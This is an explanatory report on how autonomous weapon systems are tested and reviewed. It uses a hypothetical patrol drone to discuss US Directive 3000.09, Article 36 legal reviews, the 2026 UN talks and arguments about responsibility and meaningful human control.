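# Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapon Systems During Testing and Evaluation

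## What is an autonomous weapon, and how is one tested before use?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. People design, test, approve and activate it, but software chooses the particular vehicle or building it strikes, using data from the weapon's sensors. A judgement that a gunner or pilot once made at the moment of attack therefore depends partly on what testers learned months or years earlier, on a test range or in a simulator.

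Test and evaluation means running a system under planned conditions and using the results to judge whether it is fit for use. With an ordinary weapon, testers check that it works, for example that a missile flies and its fuse goes off. They also have to find out what an autonomous weapon will attack, because a drone can hit everything it aims at and still aim at the wrong things. Human oversight at this stage means that people examine the weapon's choice of targets, as well as its accuracy, while they can still change the software or refuse to field it.

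### The weapon and its decision algorithm

The definition above follows Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) repeats it for testers and also defines a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on the tank a soldier chose is semi-autonomous. A weapon can still be autonomous if an operator watches it and can call off its attack. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the US definition expressly includes such weapons, so long as they can attack without further input.

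An autonomous weapon can find a target that nobody has pointed out to it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) describe how this usually works. Engineers give the weapon target profiles, which are sets of features its sensors and software can recognise, such as a certain outline together with a certain pattern of heat. The weapon applies force when something in its surroundings matches a profile. The people who set it up and launch it will not necessarily know which object it will hit, or where or when.

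The decision algorithm is the software that turns sensor data and programmed constraints into a choice to engage, hold fire, or refer the decision to a person. It can be a short list of hand-written rules or a neural network with millions of learned weights. The Department of Defense treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence (AI) as one means of carrying it out. Many autonomous weapons use no AI. Lundgren and Wood count missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar transmitters, and even landmines among them.

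A remotely piloted drone may have the same airframe, camera and warhead as an autonomous one, but a person chooses the target. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a remotely piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to engage. A software update could make such a drone autonomous without changing its appearance.

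Some software only advises, for example by ranking possible targets on a map for an officer, who makes the decision. The Department of Defense leaves such aids out of its guidebook if they do not physically act. This distinction is hard to maintain because the same program could later assign drones to those targets. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that commands munitions and can select and engage targets without an operator.

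Scholars and governments have argued over the definition for more than a decade. What Lundgren and Wood call the "standard view" covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without human input at the time. They find it too broad for most purposes, since read literally it includes combat dogs and perhaps propaganda chatbots. A "demanding view" adds conditions. Britain's defence ministry used to require that an autonomous system understand "higher-level intent and direction", a standard so strict that the ministry could say it had no such weapons and planned none. In September 2026 the 128 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty, agreed on basic elements of a definition (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). Their wording is close to the American one but covers only lethal systems, those able to engage a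 target "in a way that results in loss of life". The American wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that.

### A patrol drone, and the law it must fit

Suppose an army wants a patrol drone to guard a stretch of open country ten kilometres across. Before each launch, a commander marks the area on a map and sets the hours. Within those limits, the drone may engage only armoured vehicles, and it needs no further approval to do so. Its decision algorithm compares camera and infrared images with a profile of armoured vehicles. The drone fires if the match is strong, holds fire if it is weak, and radios the images to a person if it is in between. Engineers have added fixed constraints, including a ban on firing outside the area or when people on foot appear close to the target.

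This drone falls within the UN wording, even though a human chose the area and the type of target. The chair of the expert group said on 4 September 2026 that a system still counts if it selects its own targets within a class, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. He contrasted such a class with a particular formation that the attacking personnel have identified themselves.

The drone's software changes only when engineers release a new version, and it will go through four versions. The drone does not learn in flight. If it did, the software in use might differ from the software that passed, and there would be little point in testing it. Lundgren and Wood go further and argue that a state could not lawfully field a weapon able to rewrite its own programming in use, because nobody could establish beforehand what it would do.

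International humanitarian law, or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules apply directly to the drone's choices.

**Distinction** permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A tracked vehicle that matches a drone's target profile could be a troop carrier, but it could also be an armoured ambulance, which the law protects, or a bulldozer on its way to a building site. Distinction allows the drone to treat only the troop carrier as a target.

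**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Suppose a drone finds what is certainly an enemy tank, but the tank is against the wall of an occupied block of flats. Whether destroying it would justify the likely deaths inside depends on how much the tank matters to the battle that day, which a camera cannot show. Either a person weighs this before launch and gives the drone a rule to follow, or the drone has to refer the case to a person.

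**Precautions** are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. The tank is on an open road, and a bus is about to pass it. The rule governs whether the drone fires now or circles once and fires after the bus has gone.

Boulanin and colleagues conclude that a force's use of a weapon is unlawful if the force cannot limit the weapon's behaviour and effects in line with these rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends further limits in its *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026). It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. A drone designed to engage only tanks and troop carriers would probably meet both conditions, but in practice it could still fire on the bulldozer or the ambulance.

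### From requirements to fielding

The process starts with requirements, the written statement of what the weapon must do. Under US policy, testers join at this point to make sure they can measure each key requirement. Often they can't, and the Department of Defense counts requirements that are too broad, inconsistent, subjective or untestable among the main difficulties with autonomous systems. For example, a tester can't measure "The drone shall avoid civilian harm" but can measure "The drone shall hold fire on any vehicle with a red cross visible to its camera at 800 metres." A tester who objects at this stage can save the army a good deal of money, since nobody has built anything yet. Senior US officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, unless the directive exempts it, which gives them an early chance to stop the project.

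Engineers next run version 1 of the patrol drone's software through thousands of simulated patrols, varying the weather, terrain and traffic. They can include events too rare or too dangerous to stage with real vehicles. The results are of little use if the simulated images don't resemble real ones, which is one reason US rules require every simulation that supports a defence decision to be verified and validated, and accredited for a specific use. In the simulated patrols, the analysts find that version 1 fires on bulldozers. They stop the trials, and the engineers retrain the network on more pictures of building and farm machinery to produce version 2. A test iteration is one such cycle of testing a version, examining the results and changing the system.

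Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check specifications. Version 2 flies over a range with real vehicles below it, at first without live weapons, and a safety officer can end any flight. It does not target the bulldozers, but it now refers so many doubtful cases to the person at the radio that they cannot keep up. In version 3, the engineers therefore lower the certainty the drone needs to fire without a person's approval. This changes only one number in a settings file, but the drone now decides whether to fire on some doubtful vehicles that version 2 would have referred to a person. A reviewer who looks only at the hit rate could miss this.

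In operational testing, typical users operate the weapon in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its mission. Ordinary soldiers now plan the patrols with version 3, with dust on the lens, radio jamming, and a mock enemy whose vehicles are parked under trees. Evaluators then report the results and can recommend more work or judge the drone unfit, but the decision usually belongs to others. Test results inform the programme's managers and the senior officials who approve or refuse fielding.

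If they approve, units field version 3, and engineers later retrain the network on images from the theatre of war to produce version 4. Version 4 should be better because it has learned from the place where it will be used, but it is also a different weapon, and nobody can tell all the ways it differs by reading the code. Wood and Hamilton (2026) warn in *Winning by the Rules* that even small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly. Directive 3000.09 therefore calls for further testing of changes made after initial operational testing, to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse. A person can halt the process here too, by keeping version 4 off the drones until those results are in.

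The Department of Defense wants to replace the old sequence of separate stages with a continuum of overlapping contractor, developmental and operational tests. This suits software, which changes every few weeks, but it makes the stopping points harder to see because all work stops less often to wait for someone to sign off.

### Three processes that people call "review"

Officials and commentators use the word "review" for several different checks. Wood and Hamilton separate three in the American system.

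| Process | Question | The question for the patrol drone |
|---|---|---|
| Legal weapons review | Could forces use this weapon lawfully? | Are there circumstances in which a commander could launch it and comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions? |
| Senior review | Does the weapon satisfy the defence department's policy on autonomy? | Have the developers made unintended engagements unlikely enough, and secured the drone against interference? |
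| Test and evaluation | What can the system do, and where are its limits? | How often does version 3 fire on something other than an armoured vehicle, and in what conditions? |

Lawyers carry out the legal weapons review. The United States has conducted these reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, while Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them of states that have joined the protocol. A few high officials conduct the senior review, once before development and again before fielding. Engineers, analysts and military users carry out test and evaluation throughout the system's life.

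A weapon can pass one of these and fail another. The lawyers might find the patrol drone lawful for use in empty desert, but the senior officials might still reject it because an enemy could take over its radio link. Good test results do not settle the legal question. If version 3 mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank, whether that is acceptable depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area and what else the commander could have used.

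Wood and Hamilton note that all three processes draw on the same evidence. For the drone, that would mean the simulation logs, the range results, the records of training data and the description of how the army intends to use it. Sharing this evidence saves time, but any gap in the tests then affects all three approvals. If nobody drove an armoured ambulance across the range, neither the lawyers nor the senior officials have test results for ambulances.

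### Where responsibility goes when the operator leaves

With a remotely piloted drone, the last safeguard is a person watching a screen, who may notice a red cross or a bus. If the army removes that person, someone has to build the safeguard into the software before launch, and someone else has to check that it works. The Department of Defense says that responsibilities and risks for safety therefore shift from the user to the designer, developer and tester. For example, the engineer who changed one number between versions 2 and 3 decided how much doubt is too much for every vehicle that version 3 encounters. The Department also warns that black-box components, which people cannot readily inspect, may perform in unknown ways in untested situations.

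Legal responsibility also shifts toward the testers, but how far is unsettled. Boulanin and colleagues argue that respect for the law requires that people can reliably foresee a weapon's effects, limit them in use, and trace them back to the humans responsible. Testing has to provide most of that foresight, along with many of the records an investigator would need after a bad strike. The commander who launches the patrol drone still chooses the area and the hours, but she relies on what the testers told her about the drone. If they were wrong about ambulances, she has little chance of finding out in time.

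States have not agreed whether one person or several are responsible for such an attack, or how long before the attack someone may make the evaluations that the law requires. These disagreements stem from different readings of the law. Some read it as regulating only the effects of an attack. Under that reading, a force may use any mixture of humans and machines that keeps those effects lawful, and strong test evidence could largely establish that the use is lawful. Others read the law as also requiring humans to make evaluations and judgements in the conduct of operations. Under that reading, a commander would still have to make her own judgement, even with a flawless test record to inform it.

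## Who must review an autonomous weapon, and what do the rules require?

The country whose army is buying the patrol drone determines which officials must review it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds most states, while the United States follows its own policy, which is unusually detailed on autonomous weapons. At the United Nations, states agreed on some common wording in September 2026 but failed in November to start negotiating a treaty.

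These rules differ in what they require a reviewer to examine. A reviewer could replay each engagement and judge whether the drone should have fired, study aggregate test results such as the rate of wrong engagements in fog, or simply confirm that the required documents exist and that the right people have signed them. An error rate of one in a thousand can look reassuring even if most of the vehicles wrongly engaged were ambulances, which replaying the errors would reveal. Neither Article 36 nor the American directive requires anyone to replay them.

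### Article 36 of Additional Protocol I

The protocol dates from 1977, and more than 170 states have joined it. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies to buyers as well as makers, so a state that imports the patrol drone has to reach its own conclusion. Lawyers generally apply this test to the weapon's normal or expected use, because a soldier can use almost any weapon unlawfully.

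The article is a single sentence. It does not specify who must conduct the review or how, and it does not mention testing, so each state decides these matters for itself. A state has no duty to publish its conclusion or show it to other governments, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a review took place or was done well.

Read literally, Article 36 requires a legal opinion, which a state could produce from paperwork alone. This matters more for autonomous weapons than for most others. A lawyer can judge a new rifle largely from its ammunition and intended use, but no written description of a patrol drone will tell her whether it fires on ambulances. A careful reviewer would ask for the test range results, and perhaps for recordings of the doubtful cases. But the state could still claim to have complied with a two-page opinion based on the manufacturer's brochure.

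It is also unclear how much of a modern weapon the duty covers. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, examines the UN definition of September 2026, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together". An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS), required them to be "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The station would have fallen outside the earlier wording.

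The group's chair maintained that the new words mean the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a military network, one sensor may find a vehicle, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and another unit's weapon may attack it. The parts that make up "the weapon" can then change from one attack to the next. If anything that can contribute to an attack counts as part of the weapon, a state might have to review radars and data-processing software under Article 36. Sari cannot tell whether governments intended this.

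The United States, India, Israel and Turkey are among the states that have not joined the protocol. The United States reviews weapons anyway. Directive 3000.09 makes the military departments responsible for a legal review, under both domestic and international law, whenever they intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The directive is more specific than Article 36, which does not mention modifications, but it is only a policy that the department that issued it can change.

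### What Directive 3000.09 requires of testers

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023) replaced the 2012 version. It covers lethal and non-lethal weapons from design to use, but not cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or mines.

Every weapon within its scope must go through verification, which checks that a product matches its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its real purpose. The patrol drone might hold fire on every vehicle with a red cross visible at 800 metres, as specified, and still be unfit for a theatre where mud covers the crosses. Each weapon must also go through realistic developmental and operational testing, including a search for unanticipated behaviour.

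Together these checks must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request an operator's input. They must give the same confidence that the weapon is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The directive sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. This clarification is sensible, since a drone could otherwise pass every safety test by never firing, but someone must still decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable. The directive assigns a senior research official to oversee work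 on minimum thresholds.

An "unintended engagement" is one against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, and the term includes unacceptable collateral damage. To count these errors in a test, evaluators need a record of what the commander intended. For example, if a commander orders a drone to attack "armoured vehicles" and it hits an armoured ambulance, a scoring program that checks only the wording of the order would record a success, even though the commander almost certainly did not mean to include ambulances.

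In practice, testers can satisfy these requirements with aggregate results. The directive calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. An engineer would therefore build the drone so that someone could reconstruct why it fired, but nobody would have to do so for any particular shot.

### Who signs, and which weapons need no signature

The testing rules cover every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon in the directive's scope, but only some of these weapons need senior review. For those that do, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project before formal development. Approval before fielding comes from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.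 A working group from the department's policy, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff supports these officials.

| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate item |
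| Time and area of attacks | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits, or makes the weapon stop or ask | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
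| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

Much of the early review has to rely on documents because the weapon does not exist yet. The later review requires evidence from tests, but the officials check only that testers have assessed the weapon adequately and do not have to look at the underlying data. The three officials are among the busiest people in the Pentagon and will presumably read a summary. At the design stage, they confirm that a drone's way of selecting targets accounts for bulldozers and ambulances, but they do not have to confirm this separately once the drone has been built. The tests should cover it, but only if the testers thought to include those vehicles.

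Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and nor do autonomous weapons, such as jammers, that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. Autonomous defensive weapons are also exempt if an operator can step in and they either intercept sudden or massed attacks on crewed ships, vehicles or bases, or protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. All the exemptions for autonomous weapons are limited to those that target equipment ("materiel"), so a weapon meant to select and attack people on its own always needs senior approval.

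The patrol drone needs approval too, since nobody supervises its attacks and it searches for vehicles instead of intercepting an incoming strike. If the army gave it a supervisor and confined it to stopping attacks on a base, it might qualify for an exemption even with the same software. The exemption depends on intended use, and commanders need new approval before using the weapon for anything the exemption doesn't cover. For exempt weapons, a written record that the exemption applies replaces the three signatures. The department's purchasing guidance must require this record both before development and before fielding.

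In cases of "urgent military need", one of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. An army with a waiver could field the patrol drone without the three signatures, but on paper it would still have to follow the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that every weapon be designed to let the people who use it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operator", but not this phrase. American officials have defended it as deliberately flexible, because a ship's missile defences, which have seconds to react, need a different amount of human involvement from a weapon on a slow patrol.

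That is a reasonable argument against one fixed rule for every weapon, but testers cannot measure whether the level of human judgement is appropriate until somebody tells them what level the weapon needs. One official might think the patrol drone's commander exercises enough judgement by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target. Another might want the commander to see an image before each shot. Both could cite the directive, and the same test results would satisfy only one of them.

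The phrase also concerns judgement by the people who use the weapon, and the directive does not specify how far a tester's judgement can replace theirs. It also does not settle the separate question of whether morality requires human control at the moment of attack.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, the Pentagon could waive senior review of an autonomous weapon without telling Congress. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* now requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The act also added legal reviews to existing reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

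The rule requires the Pentagon only to notify Congress after it grants a waiver. Congress does not have to approve the waiver, and the weapon could be in use before the committees hear of it, though the notice gives them a basis for questions. The requirement also applies to any successor to Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by issuing a new directive.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which tells security agencies to adopt AI faster and orders an updated directive within 90 days. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, says the memo requires AI systems to be reliable, robust beyond expected conditions, steerable to the commander's intent and controllable when they drift. Government agencies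 are to do more of the testing themselves, with a dedicated test range, and accountability stays within the chain of command instead of going to an outside regulator.

The memorandum also reduces the influence of suppliers. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons, the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. Agencies must now end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. In addition, no company may disable or materially modify a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. For the patrol drone, this second rule would stop a contractor from quietly sending new software to the fleet, or from switching the drone off after finding something alarming in its decisions.

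The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, no new directive appears to be public, though the department could have finished one without releasing it. The 2023 text is therefore still the best guide to the rules, but it may soon be replaced.

The Pentagon is reorganising to get more of these weapons into service. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department wants a new headquarters for uncrewed weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its organisers are due to discuss special purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December. Under the 2023 directive, the testing rules apply whatever purchasing route a programme takes, so faster buying would not by itself remove them, though a revised directive could.

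Congress may write some of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. The draft would put the existing review process into statute and add criteria for verification, validation and testing. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds some concrete requirements. Operators must be able to supervise and stop the weapon, a fail-safe must allow manual control, and controllers must receive adequate monitoring data. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

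The draft would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. This provision comes closest of all the American ones to a review of individual decisions. With such records, an investigator could learn that the patrol drone fired on the ambulance because its outline and heat matched the profile, and that the red cross played no part in the decision. As the Arms Control Association describes the bill, it would require the military to keep the records but would not require anyone to read them.

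An incident repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses could be the most useful, because they can reveal the same software faults as fatal strikes but may never be investigated. For example, if a patrol drone locked on to an ambulance and a supervising soldier called off the attack, a repository would let testers at another base learn of the fault and add ambulances to their own trials.

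The text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, so it does not depend on one party. It is still safest to treat it as a proposal, because provisions are often changed or dropped when the two chambers settle on a joint version. The last five annual defence acts all became law in the second half of December.

### The office that checks the tests

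Much of this depends on the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office that oversees the armed services' testing. Under Directive 3000.09, it approves operational test plans for the largest programmes and others that it oversees. It evaluates whether those weapons' tests were rigorous and realistic enough, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. The Senate draft would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies that adapt.

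The office has been losing the resources to do this. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. Hegseth said the cut would remove duplicated work and save money. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. In the same year, senators proposed giving the office more work.

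An office of 46 people can read test reports from across the military and challenge a weak test plan, but it probably cannot replay engagements one by one. Cheap drones may escape its oversight entirely, because a small programme is covered only if somebody designates it. The service that wants the weapon must still test it, but perhaps nobody outside that service will examine the results closely.

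### Britain, Australia and Turkey

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, and its military lawyers carry out Article 36 reviews. In November 2024 its defence ministry added further requirements in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI in defence. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of an AI system and keep the assessment current throughout the system's life, and each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI. JSP 936 covers office software as well as weapons, but it does not cover an autonomous weapon that runs on simple hand-written rules. A good ethical risk assessment draws on test results, but an assessment can go through the whole process without anyone examining any of the weapon's choices of target.

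Australia is also a party. In a 2019 paper for the UN expert group, it described a "system of control" that begins with design and continues through testing, legal review and training to the limits on a particular mission and an evaluation afterwards. Australian officials treat the legal review as one safeguard among several. This is sensible as long as each group does its own checking. If the lawyers assume that the testers covered ambulances, and the testers assume that the commander will keep the drone away from them, none of these safeguards protects an ambulance. Testing mainly covers aggregate performance, while the evaluation after an attack is the natural place to examine an individual decision.

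Turkey makes and exports armed drones and has not joined the protocol. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate told the UN expert group on 4 September 2026 that each state should conduct legal reviews in accordance with its own obligations, and that the group's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. The delegate added that the text should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. A Turkish review could be thorough, but Turkey has not accepted an international duty to conduct one to any particular standard. A state that buys a Turkish drone might also have to review it without the source code and training data, which best explain its behaviour.

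### The UN talks

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The group spent three years on elements of a possible agreement and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. A week later its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report calls for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility, and it provides for legal reviews.

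The central requirement on evidence is that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. At a session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) the day before adoption, the chair explained a late change to this passage. The text would ensure only that a weapon can be understood, because it is difficult to ensure that someone actually understands it. For the patrol drone, an army could meet this standard by producing clear aggregate results for each kind of terrain and traffic, even if the commander had not read them.

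The chair also removed a paragraph because delegations could not agree on its verb. Some rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control.

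Campaigners had hoped for legal duties. In its March statement *Box IV* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition asked the group to turn its text into a binding instrument. It also wanted to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to the section on legal review, because the phrase implied that the measures in that section went beyond those obligations.

The review conference in November was the chance to begin negotiating such an instrument. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty and is scathing about the result, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording changed on the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft would still have called on states to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "negotiate"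 had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. That is a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but the convention requires consensus.

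## Should people review the weapon's decisions at all?

An army can satisfy both Article 36 and Directive 3000.09 without anyone replaying a single engagement by its patrol drone. People who want more review argue that somebody must be answerable for a weapon's foreseeable harm, that legal terms such as "excessive" call for human judgement, and that a state must test its weapons rigorously before using them. These arguments support substantial human review, but not review of every decision. Many critics of autonomous weapons object that no review before an attack can be enough.

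### Someone must be answerable

The argument from answerability has four steps:

1. If an army can foresee that a weapon will sometimes attack the wrong people, some person must be answerable for that harm.
2. It is unfair to hold people answerable for harm that they could neither foresee nor prevent.
3. Once the patrol drone is in the air, nobody chooses its targets, so the people best placed to foresee and prevent its mistakes are those who test and approve it.
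4. They can do this only if they know what the drone chooses to attack, so somebody has to review its decisions.

Few people reject the first step outright, but some would hold the state responsible instead of a person. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wants a regime of "war torts" that makes states responsible, because no individual intends the harm in the way criminal law requires. Victims might then receive compensation, and states would have a financial reason to test well. But the regime would not establish whose job it was to notice that the drone fires on ambulances.

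People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that neither can fairly be blamed for the actions of a machine that learns, because neither can predict its future behaviour, even in principle. He thought society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

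The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007, asking whether the programmer, the commander or the machine itself could be held responsible. The programmer does not control what the weapon goes on to do, and may have warned the army about its limits. The commander does not pick the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

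One reply is that the people who test and approve the weapon can bear the responsibility. The patrol drone is an easier case than the one Matthias had in mind, because its software does not learn in flight. Testers can find out which kinds of vehicle the drone's version 3 software confuses with tanks, and roughly how often, even though nobody can predict which vehicle it will wrongly attack next. An official who approves the drone knowing those figures has accepted a known risk. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) compares this earlier responsibility to that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to steer properly when he crashes but is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

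The comparison is limited because everyone knows what alcohol does to drivers, while the official knows about the drone mainly what testers have told her. If nobody tested the drone with an ambulance, somebody is at fault, since ambulances are common in war and any competent tester would think of them. But if the drone fails in a way that no reasonable tester would have looked for, perhaps nobody is to blame. Testing therefore narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it. The fourth step also proves less than it seems to, because testers need to know the pattern of the drone's choices, and they can learn it from well-chosen cases.

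### What a reviewer has to know

People are responsible for what they approve only if they understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, tracking and tracing, for "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners had made popular without defining it precisely.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. For the factual part, they borrow from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For the patrol drone, this means roughly:

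- If the vehicle were a troop carrier, the drone would classify it as one.
- If the vehicle were an ambulance, the drone would not classify it as a troop carrier.

Both statements have to hold in a wide variety of conditions, so correct answers on one test range do not establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A drone could make the same mistake if every tank in its trials stood on mud and every civilian vehicle on tarmac. It would score perfectly in those trials, then mistake a tractor in a field for a tank. To test tracking, a reviewer therefore has to ask for trials with tractors on mud and tanks on tarmac. No system will get every case right, so someone has to decide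 how reliable it must be.

The moral part of tracking is harder to test. The relevant reasons may belong to commanders, designers or legislators, and people can disagree about whose reasons count. The reasons may also be bad. In one of the paper's examples, a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what she wants and she understands it perfectly, and she is guilty of the attack. A reviewer therefore has to judge the instructions themselves, as well as how faithfully the drone carries them out.

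**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

An army can easily have one office that understands the weapon and another that accepts responsibility for it. Suppose the engineer who lowered the firing threshold in version 3 knows that the drone now attacks some doubtful vehicles, but assumes that the commander will keep it away from roads. The commander accepts responsibility for the launch, but believes that the drone is more cautious than it is. Neither means any harm, and the records may be complete, but nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

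A reviewer could be the person who satisfies the tracing condition. She would need to know how this version treats vehicles it should leave alone, in what conditions the test results stop being reliable, what has changed since the previous version, and what nobody has tested. She would also need to know that she will share the blame if her approval turns out to be wrong. Finally, she would need the power to refuse approval, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to prevent bad outcomes, and she could not prevent them without it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes the task as closing a "control-gap" by building systems whose risk is morally acceptable, rather than finding someone to blame.

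The commander cannot easily take over this work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. They doubt that commanders will manage all this just because procedures require it. An airline pilot similarly relies on mechanics and inspectors, but still has a duty to check the aircraft or have someone check it, and its designers have a duty to make checking possible. By the same reasoning, the engineers have a duty to give the drone's reviewer records that she can follow.

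### Why "excessive" calls for judgement

Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so deciding whether harm is "excessive" under the proportionality rule requires judgment as well as calculation. Software can apply a proxy, such as "hold fire if more than two people are within 50 metres". Defenders of human review conclude that a person must judge whether the proxy gives acceptable results.

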